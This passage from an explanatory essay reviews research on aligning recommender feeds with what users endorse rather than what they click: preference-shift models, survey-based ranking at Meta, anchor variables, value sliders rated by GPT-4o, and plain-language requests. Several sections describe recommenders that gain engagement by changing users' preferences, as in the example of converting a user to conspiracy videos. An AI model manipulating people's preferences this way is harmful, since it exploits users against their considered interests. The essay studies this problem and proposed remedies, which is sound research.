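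The fourth premise needs evidence too, because a system that ignores second-order preferences might still satisfy them by luck. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Without any reward, 78% set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose to. However, the experiment concerns how long people use their phones rather than which items a recommender selects, and most of the screen time remained even with the limits.

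This argument is a good reason for a company to look beyond behaviour, especially passive behaviour such as viewing time. But it doesn't show that every recommender trained on behaviour frustrates its users. In the 2023 Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall and objected mainly to the political ones.

### What young adults said about their news feeds

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studies this gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. In late 2024, participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The posts ranged from fact-checks and science to conspiracy theories and highly partisan pages. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted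 similar content in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content at most one coin.

In interviews, participants who showed a gap each designed a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They named the values that should guide the feed, then ranked or threw out 15 posts while explaining their choices. Finally, they compared the result with the same posts ranked by their engagement on Facebook.

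In the survey, participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. The feeds they designed resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did. Eleven of the 20 participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a guiding value, nine mentioned informative content, and five mentioned entertainment. Participants also made trade-offs. One hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up hostility between the parties, and another put CNN next to Fox News so that neither would dominate.

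Four participants produced something closer to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning that a company wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. So a person can sincerely endorse a value without being able to recognize the posts that serve it.

The study is better evidence of how people reason about feeds than of how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who showed no gap, so everyone in the final sample had one. By the numbers they report, 34 of the 38 people who reached that stage of the survey showed a gap, but the test was lenient if it treated each type of post separately. Dividing ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each 1.25, so giving a post one coin hardly counts as rejecting it. Only four participants were Republicans, and three were among the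 exceptions.

Kim and colleagues used fictional people so that participants wouldn't feel they had to present their own habits in a good light. But people may recommend for others what they wouldn't choose for themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that participants might reason differently about their own feeds. The interview may also have changed the preferences it was meant to measure. One participant said it had made them realize that the "For You" page often showed things that didn't interest them. The participant may have discovered an existing preference, or the hour of reflection may have created it.

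### Whose preferences count when a feed changes them

If an interview can shift what someone wants in an hour, a feed can presumably do so over five years. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of the person should then judge the system. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy videos at first, but watching just one makes him like them. Each such video is worth −100 under his original preferences and +100 under his new ones.

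V(x | u) is the value of item x according to outlook u. A recommender that learns from engagement over time in effect adds up V(x₁ | u₁) + V(x₂ | u₂) + V(x₃ | u₃), judging each video by the user's outlook when he sees it. Suppose Bob values conspiracy videos at −100 each, but watching one changes his outlook so that he values them at +100. Three of them then score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the recommender is rewarded for converting him. Judged only by his first outlook, the three videos score −300, and judged only by his last, they score +300.

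| Who judges | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The self at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The earliest self | The system holds people to views they might outgrow |
| The latest self | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up content |
| The self that would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path |
| Every self the person could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

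Deferring to Bob's earliest self seems safe only because the story starts before he believes in conspiracies. If he already believed in them when the system first learned his preferences, the same rule would keep him believing and even pull him back if he began to doubt. The rule also doesn't always prevent unwanted change. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original ambition will push him into that life and keep encouraging him even after he comes to hate it.

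Making a recommender short-sighted only partly helps. A system that looked one step ahead wouldn't convert Bob, because the first video carries a penalty of 100. It might still serve clickbait, which brings engagement immediately and erodes the user's trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence people would object to or is too cautious to be very useful.

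### Estimating and penalizing induced shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check a recommender before release. The method trains a model on logs of the lists users saw and the items they chose, so that it can infer from each user's history what she will prefer next. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, for instance that people are more likely to pick items they value more.

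The model can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. The new recommender proposes a list, the model predicts the user's choice, and this choice becomes part of her history for the next round. After many rounds, the researchers can see where her preferences would drift.

To judge the drift, they compare it with "safe shifts", meaning changes they have some reason to trust. They use two. One is no change at all, so that the user's initial preferences do the judging. The other is the change she would undergo with a recommender that picked items at random, which they call her natural preference shift. A recommender trained with the penalty tries to maximize this sum:

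V(x | preferences now) + a · V(x | initial preferences) + b · V(x | preferences after a random feed)

In the experiments, a and b both equal 1. If the system changes a user's tastes and then satisfies the new ones, the first term is high and the other two are low. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated runs of ten steps each.

| Preferences that judge the chosen items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
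|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender produced the most engagement by drawing users to one region of the space of tastes, where their choices were more predictable. Their eventual choices had no value when judged by their original preferences. The penalty cut engagement by about 30% but kept users much closer to both baselines. The penalty worked nearly as well, with a sum of 15.52, when the researchers trained the recommender on the learned model instead of the true simulated users.

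All of this happened in a simulation that the researchers designed to reward manipulation. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and the simulated users had none. The 2022 paper uses "preferences" to mean whatever drives immediate choices, which is close to momentary wants. The penalty would therefore do little to help the clickbait reader, because her initial preferences already favour clickbait and a feed that kept supplying it would cause no shift to penalize.

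The choice of baseline is a deeper problem. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude standard, since people often change their tastes for good reasons. Ideally, they would know how a user's tastes would develop if she could survey everything available and choose freely, and they use a random feed as a substitute. But a random feed also influences her tastes. If most of a site's stock is gossip, a random selection will mostly be gossip, and the user's "natural" development will reflect what people upload. Using a chronological feed or an empty screen as the baseline would give different results again.

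The sixteen-year-old's initial preferences are those of an eleven-year-old, and few people would want them to govern what she sees. The method is more useful as a warning. If a new recommender would move thousands of teenagers towards the same narrow set of videos, and other recommenders would not, somebody should find out why before release. Judging whether the change is bad requires some view of what makes a change good or bad.

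### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues believe that preferences are the wrong basis for an account of endorsement. A ranking of options records what a person chose but not why. Someone who puts career before family has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. When a person's preferences change, comparing the old and new rankings doesn't show whether she learned something or somebody wore her down.

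They argue that writing values down as plain text doesn't solve this. A slogan such as "family values" may express a considered position on raising children or signal loyalty to a political camp, and a system that has only the words can't distinguish the two. They propose "thick" models, which set conditions on what counts as a value and record how values relate to one another and to reasons.

In one such model, a person's value consists of the things she pays attention to when making a choice that matters to her, excluding those that are only means to something else. When a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant should find out what she cares about, which might be energy and the pleasure of moving rather than better blood tests. For the teenager, a designer would ask what she looks for in the tutorials. If she values making things with her friends, a feed that has replaced that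 time together with solitary watching fails her by her own standard, even though it satisfies her preferences perfectly.

Thick models also offer a way to compare a person's earlier and later selves. Edelman and colleagues draw on philosophers who count one value as an improvement on another if it corrects an error or omission in the other, or explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. Someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see both as parts of respect for the other person. She can then explain what she had missed, which gives her later self a better claim to authority than it would have just from coming later.

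This test is less decisive than it sounds, because Bob will also say that his conversion opened his eyes. To reject his account, a designer has to judge that the conspiracies are false, and Bob's own values don't settle that. Defenders of preferences can add that preferences could also represent reasons if the options were described in enough detail. Edelman and colleagues reply that this would make the models impractically large, which is an engineering objection rather than one of principle. They also admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. For now, their criticism of what preference data leave out is stronger than their plan for building a feed.

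### Paternalism and mere aspiration

Serving users what they endorse instead of what they click on may seem paternalistic, because it interferes with their choices for their own good. How serious this concern is depends largely on who set the standard. If the clickbait reader asks for fewer such headlines and the feed then shows her fewer, it is applying her own rule, much as the phone limits in Allcott's experiment did for people who chose them.

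A rule that a user sets for herself may still conflict with what she wants later. In another example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that request and order her a burger. Refusing would override what she wants now, while complying would defeat the purpose of her earlier request. One compromise is to let her cancel the rule at any time but have the change take effect the next morning. A feed can restrict users even less by ranking clickbait low while leaving it available to anyone who searches for it.

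The objection is much stronger when a company guesses what users would endorse. Informed preferences are especially easy to abuse, because a company can defend almost any ranking by claiming that users would want it if they knew more. Edelman and colleagues say that thick models avoid imposing a vision of the good life because they specify only the form of values, as a grammar specifies the form of sentences but not their content. But one of their versions doesn't count acquiring wealth as a value because it is merely a means, and someone who has built his life around making a fortune might take that as a judgment on him.

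Ranking by clicks also decides for users, because it favours their impulses over their considered wishes without anyone asking which they prefer. This is a reason to ask users, and to let them see and correct the answer, but it doesn't justify deciding for them.

Sceptics also object that reflective answers are mere aspiration, like New Year's resolutions. Brown partly agrees and calls his account aspirational, but he holds that our second-order desires make us who we really are even when we fail to act on them. This seems too strong, because a man who has happily watched cookery programmes for twenty years has shown a good deal about who he is, even if his survey answers suggest otherwise.

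But some aspirations come with evidence of commitment. People who set a limit they can't easily override, and keep it for weeks, have given something up for what they say they want. Most survey answers require no such sacrifice, so they deserve less weight on their own. The app could show the man who asks for serious news two reports a day for a month, then ask whether he was glad of them. If he skipped them all and still wants them there, the designer knows that he likes being offered serious news more than reading it, and can give it one place in the feed instead of ten.

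## How a system can learn what users endorse

A news app can show one user serious reports for a month and then ask whether he was glad to have them. A platform with millions of users can't do that for every user and every kind of post, so it has to estimate what people would endorse from evidence it can collect more easily. It can survey a sample of users about individual items, combine many kinds of behaviour into one estimate, let people choose the values used to rank their feeds, or let them request what they want in their own words.

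### Item-level surveys

Bill Ready, the chief executive of Pinterest, calls some engaging content "the car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today. Users who look at such content probably wouldn't ask for more of it, and a survey about individual items lets them say so.

Survey answers can also carry information that a click doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if someone likes a photo of a singer at an awards show, the platform can't tell whether she likes the show, the singer or the dress. Most engagement data also comes from a small minority of very active users. Surveys avoid this bias because platforms usually pick at random whom to ask and which item to ask about.

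Picking people at random doesn't make their answers representative, though, since many skip the question. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta dealt with this on a large video feed. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team surveyed users in 18 countries straight after a video, even if they had skipped the video. The team then used age, region and past activity to estimate how likely each user was to respond, and gave more weight to answers from users who were less likely to. If new users respond half as often as established ones, for instance, each new user's answer counts twice as much. This corrects only for differences the company can measure. If people who resent the app skip its surveys more often than otherwise similar users, their views will still be underrepresented.

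The team next trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video. It used inputs such as the video's topic, the user's past activity and the predicted chance of a like. Training on clear answers alone worked better, so they left out the neutral ones. The prediction p then changes a video's ranking score as follows:

- if p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount α
- if p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p)
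- otherwise the score stays the same

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5 (invented values), a prediction of 0.80 adds 0.05, a prediction of 0.60 adds nothing, and a prediction of 0.20 subtracts 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. The team set the upper threshold so that 80% of promoted videos would get a favourable answer. They aimed for only 60% accuracy on demotions, so roughly four in ten demoted videos could be ones that would have got a favourable answer.

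The choice of question matters at least as much as the modelling. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions, which asked whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched her interests, and how likely she was to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question had its own sample of about 60,000 to 76,000 answers. Without any survey answer, a model could predict with 78% accuracy whether a user would return the next day. Adding her answer to the question about returning raised accuracy to 83%, while adding her answer to the "worth your time" question left it at 78%.

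Meta therefore tested the question about returning in its ranking. Over 14 days, use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the rise. These results are encouraging for a company that wants retention without more complaints, but the question doesn't measure endorsement. The man who watches street fights in bed may know that he will be back tomorrow and wish that he wouldn't be. The "worth your time" question comes closer to measuring what he would endorse. Its failure to predict his return gives a company a reason to drop it, but doesn't show that it measures the wrong thing.

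### What the industry workshop reported

Outsiders know little about how well such predictions work, so the workshop organized by Cunningham and colleagues is unusually useful. Five of the seven platforms represented among its 18 participants were already using item-level surveys. The practice may be less common elsewhere, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute found the use of surveys as a ranking signal "far from pervasive".

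One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, which is weak. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a model with this correlation puts two random items in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such a model can still improve a feed as a whole, despite being wrong about many individual posts, because a feed picks a few items from hundreds of candidates and small advantages add up. On the same assumption, the tenth of items with the highest predictions would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above the average.

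Several platforms also found that the same model was more accurate for some kinds of content than for others (the workshop's example was cats and politics), and for some users than for others. A model that is accurate about cats but poor on politics would help least on politics, where engagement and quality conflict most.

Participants also described how much the answers depend on wording. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get different responses. On five-point scales most people choose 4 or 5, and asking whether a video was "worth your time" hardly separates decent videos from excellent ones, because both easily qualify. A 2018 YouTube survey avoided this problem by offering one unfavourable option and four favourable ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

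A company can abuse this sensitivity by trying several innocent-sounding questions until it finds one whose answers support a change it already wanted, then telling the public that users asked for the change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers lined up with its existing measures of misinformation. The resulting feed may well be better, but it is weaker evidence of what users endorse, because the company would have discarded a question that gave another result.

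In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although other survey questions did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether survey models correlate with retention.

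### Giving behaviour a meaning with an anchor variable

Survey answers are scarce, while behaviour is plentiful but hard to interpret. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses one rare action with a clearer meaning to interpret the common ones. It treats value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if she doesn't. The aim is to estimate P(V = 1 | behaviour), the probability that she values the item given everything she did with it. A platform could use this probability in place of a sum of clicks and replies with hand-set weights.

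The rare action is called the anchor variable, and designers must be willing to assume what it means. Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's notifications about recommended tweets and used the "See less often" button as the anchor. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value and, as a starting point, that users value half of all notifications.

A button that users press only on notifications they don't value can help a system estimate how strongly other actions, such as retweets, indicate value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all notifications are unwanted and that users press the button on 2% of those, or 1% of the total. Suppose also that they press it on 0.1% of the notifications they retweet. If users press the button on 2% of unwanted notifications whether or not they retweet them, then 0.1 / 2 = 5% of the retweeted notifications were unwanted. A retweet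 therefore implies a 95% probability that the user valued the notification.

The same calculation fails for clicks. People often open a tweet before they decide that they want fewer like it, so they might press the button after 3% of clicks. That would make 3 / 2 = 150% of clicked notifications unwanted, which is impossible. The simplest model that Milli and colleagues tried had this problem and gave negative probabilities for almost every action.

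They solved it by letting the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had opened the tweet. For example, if users press the button on 3% of clicked notifications and 40% of clicked notifications are unwanted, they press it on 3 / 0.4 = 7.5% of the unwanted ones. The model can then use that figure as a reference for interpreting other behavior after a click. To estimate such shares of unwanted notifications, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had picked. They made the very rough guess that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others.

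They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The table gives the probability of value after some of the actions, first from a model that ignores the link between opening a tweet and pressing the button, then from the full model.

| Action | Link ignored | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video in the tweet | 0.25 | 0.77 |
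| Following a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Staying on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The starting probability is 0.50, so in the first model most actions count against a tweet. The full model can also account for combinations of actions, which a weighted sum of separate actions can't. A long stay in the app suggests a value of 0.91 if the user opened the notification from her phone's home screen, but 0.64 if she clicked on it while already in the app, where she might have stayed anyway.

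The figure for replies is poor evidence of endorsement. In the later study of X's feed, replies were a very weak signal of what a person values, and among Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. The two findings are compatible because the model defines value entirely by the anchor, so a valuable tweet here is roughly one that didn't make the user want fewer notifications. Someone who writes an angry reply is unlikely to press "See less often" afterwards, perhaps because she enjoys the quarrel, so the model scores the tweet as valuable. A reader who gives in to clickbait every time would also appear thoroughly satisfied.

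A different anchor would give a different notion of value. Milli and colleagues decided against using the "favourite" button as the anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely. They recommend asking users why they press a button before building a model on it.

Milli and colleagues borrow five kinds of evidence from educational testing to judge whether the resulting number measures value. More engagement can't prove that it does, since the method exists because engagement and value differ. A designer can check whether the recorded actions cover enough of what "value" means, whether people act for the supposed reasons, whether actions relate to one another as expected, whether the measure agrees with outside evidence such as surveys, and what happens once a platform ranks by it. The researchers carry out only the check on how actions relate, and report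 that the full model puts them in a sensible order. But they had added the link to the button after an earlier version gave an order that made no sense, so they had partly selected for a sensible order. A comparison with survey answers would be a much harder test.

### Learning from return visits

A platform can also look at what users do after a session. If quarrels keep someone online for two hours one evening but she then stays away for a week, her absence may be better evidence of what she endorses than the two hours online.

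*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) contains a simple model of this. Each user has a rate at which she interacts with the platform. The rate rises after an item whose utility to her, β, exceeds a natural decay, α, and falls when β is less than α. After a long run of poor recommendations, the rate reaches zero and she leaves. Since a long run of good ones would raise the rate without limit, which no real person could sustain, the model adds a level of interest between 0 and 1 that falls as she consumes more.

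A model like this can be inverted to estimate utility from when users return. If users come back sooner after one kind of item than after another, other things being equal, the first kind probably gave them more utility. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses temporal point processes, which model when events occur, to separate utility from engagement. The title refers to a person's reflective side, which in Kleinberg and colleagues' model decides whether to open the app at all.

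Return visits provide much less evidence than a log of clicks. A session of forty videos produces one return visit, and the model has to divide the credit among all forty. Exams, holidays and notifications also affect when people come back. A user who stays away for three days may have disliked what she saw, or she may have liked it and had enough.

Some of the most useful items make users less likely to return. A clear video on fixing a dripping tap ends the viewer's need for videos about taps, and a job advert that gets someone hired ends their search. A system that learned only from return visits would count both as failures. Since people also return out of habit or for lack of an alternative, return visits work best as a check on engagement, for example to identify content that holds people's attention at first but drives them away within weeks.

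### Letting users set the values

All of these methods infer what a user values without letting her see or correct the result. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a system that users control. It reranks posts from X by the 19 basic human values in Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition, achievement and power. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours, such as caring and equality, share a motive, and values on opposite sides, such as tradition and independent thought, tend to conflict.

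The language model GPT-4o reads each post with its images and links, and rates how strongly it expresses each value. The scale runs from 0 to 6, and 0 means that the value is absent or that the post contradicts it. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The system multiplies every rating by the matching weight and adds up the results, an operation called a dot product:

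score = w₁ · v₁ + w₂ · v₂ + … + w₁₉ · v₁₉

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the other values at 0. The posts and ratings here are invented.

| Post | Caring | Tradition | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours raise money for a sick child | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Photos of a village harvest festival | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| A businessman boasts of crushing a rival | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5.0 |

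The fundraiser comes first. If she moves tradition up one notch to 0.75, it scores 5.75 and the festival 6.5, so they change places.

Under this formula, a photo of a cat that expresses none of the 19 values scores 0, so it ranks below every post that expresses a value she favours, however faintly. A post that sneers at the fundraiser also scores 0, unless it expresses another value she has weighted, because the scale gives an attack on caring the same score as no mention of it. In the experiments, reranked feeds expressed more of every value on average, including values users hadn't asked for, so people who wanted a kinder feed may also have got a more earnest one.

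### Checking the labels

The ranking can only be as good as the ratings, and there is no correct answer to how much tradition a tweet expresses. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4o's ratings of 4,562 posts with those of human annotators, at least four per post.

The distance between an annotator's rating and the average of the other annotators' ratings was 1.07 points, compared with 0.95 points between GPT-4o's rating and the human average.

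GPT-4o is thus slightly closer to the consensus than a typical person. The comparison slightly favours the model, because an average of all the annotators is steadier than an average that leaves one out. The consensus is also unreliable when people differ by more than a point on a seven-step scale. If half the readers see a post about a traditional wedding as warm and half as a jibe at other families, the average describes neither group's reading.

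People did better than GPT-4o on three values: stimulation, hedonism and achievement. The gap was at most 0.21 points, but the team found that stimulation and hedonism were also the values most strongly expressed in X's own ranking. Their finding that X favours personal values over social ones therefore depends partly on some of the less reliable labels.

### Two tests of recognition

The first experiment, in March 2025, tested one value at a time. Its 141 participants, all in the United States, filled in a standard questionnaire about their values, and a browser extension collected posts from each person's For You feed. Participants then saw two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They said which feed contained more of that value. Each participant did this four times, with a different value and a fresh pool of up to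 about 270 posts each time.

Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of the trials, and 37% of them were right all four times, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. They recognized feeds ranked by caring in 90% of trials and feeds ranked by independent action in 62%, but did no better than chance with interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others. Some values may be harder to explain to a lay person, and X's ranking may already favour posts about novelty and independence, so reranking by those values changes less.

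In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feeds change. Some could move only one slider, others up to two, three, four or five, and others all 19. Afterwards they tried to pick out the feed that followed their own settings. Those who had moved one slider succeeded in 72.6% of trials, and those who had moved several succeeded in 61.5%. Success didn't fall much further when people moved more than two sliders.

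Guessing alone would be right 50% of the time, so these percentages overstate how often people recognized their feed. If people either recognize a feed or guess, a success rate of 76.1% means that they recognized it about 52% of the time. The figure is 45% for one slider and only 23% for several, so in a given trial most people who combined values couldn't tell which feed was theirs. The drop from one slider to several comes from an analysis the team hadn't planned, and the planned test found no significant decline.

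Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, settings matched the values they reported in the questionnaire moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.39. Ranking posts by these settings produced an order almost unrelated to X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The measurement doesn't establish this, because ranking the same posts by length would probably have looked just as unrelated to X's order. The users may also have wanted to look good to the researchers watching them, which would make it hard to turn down a slider marked "Caring". Their settings mainly brought up posts about the welfare of others.

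### Which list of values to offer

Schwartz's list is short enough for a screen of sliders, and researchers have tested it in many countries. But its values are abstract, so a user who is tired of sarcasm has no slider for it. Alexandria, a library of values for reranking social media, draws on six value systems, including those of the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Abraham Maslow, and offers some plain options such as "cheerful" and "knowledge".

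Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that Alexandria doesn't record which values support or oppose one another, even though every ranking has to favour some at the expense of others. The objection is weaker because their own system's sliders also move independently. A user can turn up tradition and independent thought together without getting a warning, and the researchers admit that the interface hides such conflicts. Schwartz's circle would give their system a practical advantage if the software used it, for example by showing the user two posts that her settings pull in opposite directions and asking which she would rather see.

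### Requests in plain language

No list can cover a request like "respectful posts by people I disagree with, but nothing about politics after eight". Language models make it possible to accept such requests directly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add one more term to the usual ranking score:

score(u, i, r) = base score(u, i) + w · v(u, i, r)

Here r is the request, and v(u, i, r) is an estimate of how satisfied user u would be with item i given that request. The base score still includes predicted engagement because nobody will describe all their tastes in a sentence.

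With a billion items, asking a language model for v on each one would take a billion calls per request. Carroll and colleagues instead have a large model make such judgments in advance and train two smaller models to imitate them. One turns each item into a list of numbers, which the platform can store, and the other does the same for each request when it arrives. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives the estimate of v, so a new request needs only one model call.

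At this speed, the system can use the request to choose which items to fetch as well as how to order them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues could only reorder posts that X had already selected, so a user who asked for posts expressing achievement saw none if the batch contained none.

Carroll and colleagues built their system for films, using a public collection of 32 million ratings. One language model wrote requests on behalf of the people in the collection, and another judged how well films fitted them, which produced 220,000 training examples. For the request "Movies with a green ogre", the system listed *Shrek 2* and *Shrek*, then filled the rest of the list with *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. It ranks films by fit, so it cannot report that nothing else matches.

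In practice, the researchers combined each film's rank in two lists, one by engagement and one by request, because the raw scores didn't mix well. Suppose film A is 1st by engagement and 40th by request, and film B is 30th and 2nd. If the request has weight w and engagement has weight 1 − w, B overtakes A once w is above 0.43. A platform that set w at 0.3 could advertise a box for requests and still show film A first. Letting users adjust w, an option the researchers suggest, would make a low weight on requests harder to hide.

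To test how far requests can steer the system, they took pairs of people from the data and checked how closely the first person's recommendations could be made to resemble the second's, using either genre and decade filters alone or those filters plus requests. They report that requests gave fine-grained control. In a test with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, participants felt more in control and more satisfied than with traditional controls. Engagement didn't fall, but with so few people, only a large fall would have been detectable.

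The main weakness is that language models both wrote the training requests and decided which films satisfied them. This matters little for a request about ogres, but a user who asks for "respectful posts" gets the model's idea of respect and may not notice where it differs from her own. Surveying people about the items they received after a request would show how often the two differ.

### Controls that few people use

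Some platforms already let users shape their feeds. In 2022, Facebook added prompts that ask users whether they want to see more or less of a kind of post. On Bluesky, people can subscribe to feeds that others have designed, and tools such as Graze help them write their own. Malki and colleagues (2025) used language models to build Bluesky feeds from users' descriptions, and concluded that people should be able to make small changes while reading instead of setting up a feed as a separate task.

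But most people leave controls alone. At most of the platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users touched any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. In Meta's internal research, young users found changing their notification settings overwhelming. Carroll and colleagues also cite Mozilla research that found such controls often ineffective, which gives people a sensible reason to stop trying.

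Users who keep a default setting may not be content with it, as Meta's own figures on hiding the number of likes suggest. When people had to switch the feature on, 0.72% did so. When it was on from the start, 35% left it on. If settings expressed considered wishes, the two figures would be about equal. Neither figure shows how many people would endorse hidden likes after thinking about it. Likewise, the share of users who keep a feed's default weights doesn't show how many would endorse them.

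Feedback from the few people who use controls can improve recommendations for everyone else. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict clicks on the small X that hides a post, and used the predictions in ranking. Users' answers about whether posts were "worth your time" improved by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8 to 10% less common. However, some people report or block posts to reduce an opponent's reach, so platforms limit how much any one person's signals count or give users trust scores.

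Plain-language requests may make it easier for people to say what they want, because they don't have to search through menus. Participants in the workshop also saw this potential, but doubted that users who won't press a button would write whole sentences. An agent that asks users about their goals in conversation would do some of that work for them.

### From a recognizable feed to a beneficial one

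The experiments with Schwartz's values usefully show that a setting has a visible effect, but participants only had to say which feed matched a value. Nobody asked them in that test which feed they would rather have, and the experiment took one session. A user who turns up the setting for concern for nature may get twenty posts about burning forests, recognize the feed at once, and close the app feeling worse. A beneficial feed can also be hard to recognize. For example, a reader who asks for fewer insults may not notice that there are fewer.

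The Letterboxd study comes somewhat closer to showing a benefit because it measured satisfaction, and the audit of Twitter comes closer still because it asked people whether they wanted each tweet. To show one, researchers would need to randomly assign people to feeds ranked by their own settings, keep them on those feeds for some weeks, and then ask whether they want to keep the settings and how they have been.

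Such a study would have to be very large to detect changes in general well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes usually move broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group. Even the larger slider experiment had only 250 in total. Narrower outcomes are more promising. One platform said that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found it very hard to raise overall well-being. Another suggested asking people about a whole session, which some platforms do when the user next opens the app. After a break, users can judge the whole session rather than just the last video they watched.

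## Goods that go beyond the individual user

A feed that gave every user exactly what they endorse could still leave a town worse off. It can harm people who don't use the app, such as a shopkeeper hurt by a false story, and their losses don't appear in any user's clicks, survey answers or settings.

A feed can respect each reader's considered wishes and still harm public debate, though this harm is harder to see. Suppose 10,000 people can vote on the new local tax, and each would need twenty minutes to understand it. One vote almost never decides the result, so a reader can reasonably prefer to spend those minutes on football, and the feed will let her. If everyone does the same, the town votes without understanding the tax, although all 10,000 might prefer a town where most voters had read the report. No reader can bring that about by changing her own settings, because most of the benefit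 to her comes from what other people read.

Rankings also affect what people produce. A reporter who attends council meetings may deter officials from cheating, which benefits residents who never open her articles. If feeds send readers only to what they personally want, her newspaper may stop paying for the work. BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the reverse case, in which a ranking rewarded a publisher's most divisive posts.

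Designers who want to serve such goods have to define them as precisely as they define engagement. Researchers have quantified two such goods, diversity and bridging.

### Diversity measured against a view of democracy

Normative diversity is variety judged by what a particular view of democracy requires of the news. A metric of how much the items in a feed differ from one another doesn't show which differences matter to citizens. The legal scholar Natali Helberger has described what news recommenders would do under several models of democracy, and Sanne Vrijenhoek, Helberger and colleagues have developed metrics for four of these models.

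| Model | What citizens need | What the feed should do |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Freedom to follow their own interests | Match each reader's interests and reading level |
| Participatory | Enough shared knowledge to take part | Show most readers the same main stories, with viewpoints in proportion to their support |
| Deliberative | Reasoned exchange between equals | Show the same main stories in a calm tone, with equal room for each viewpoint |
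| Critical | Challenges to those in power | Give extra room to marginalized people and views, including angry ones |

The metrics cover five properties. Calibration measures how closely a feed matches its reader's interests and reading level, and fragmentation measures how far different readers see different stories. Activation measures how emotional the articles are. Representation compares the viewpoints in the feed with a target mix, and alternative voices measures how much space the feed gives minority groups. High fragmentation is acceptable under the liberal model but a fault under the deliberative one.

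Representation is the easiest to work through on a small feed. Suppose a reader gets five articles about the tax, of which four argue for it and one against, and 80% of the town supports the tax. In later work, Vrijenhoek and colleagues measure the distance between a feed's mix P and the target mix Q with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

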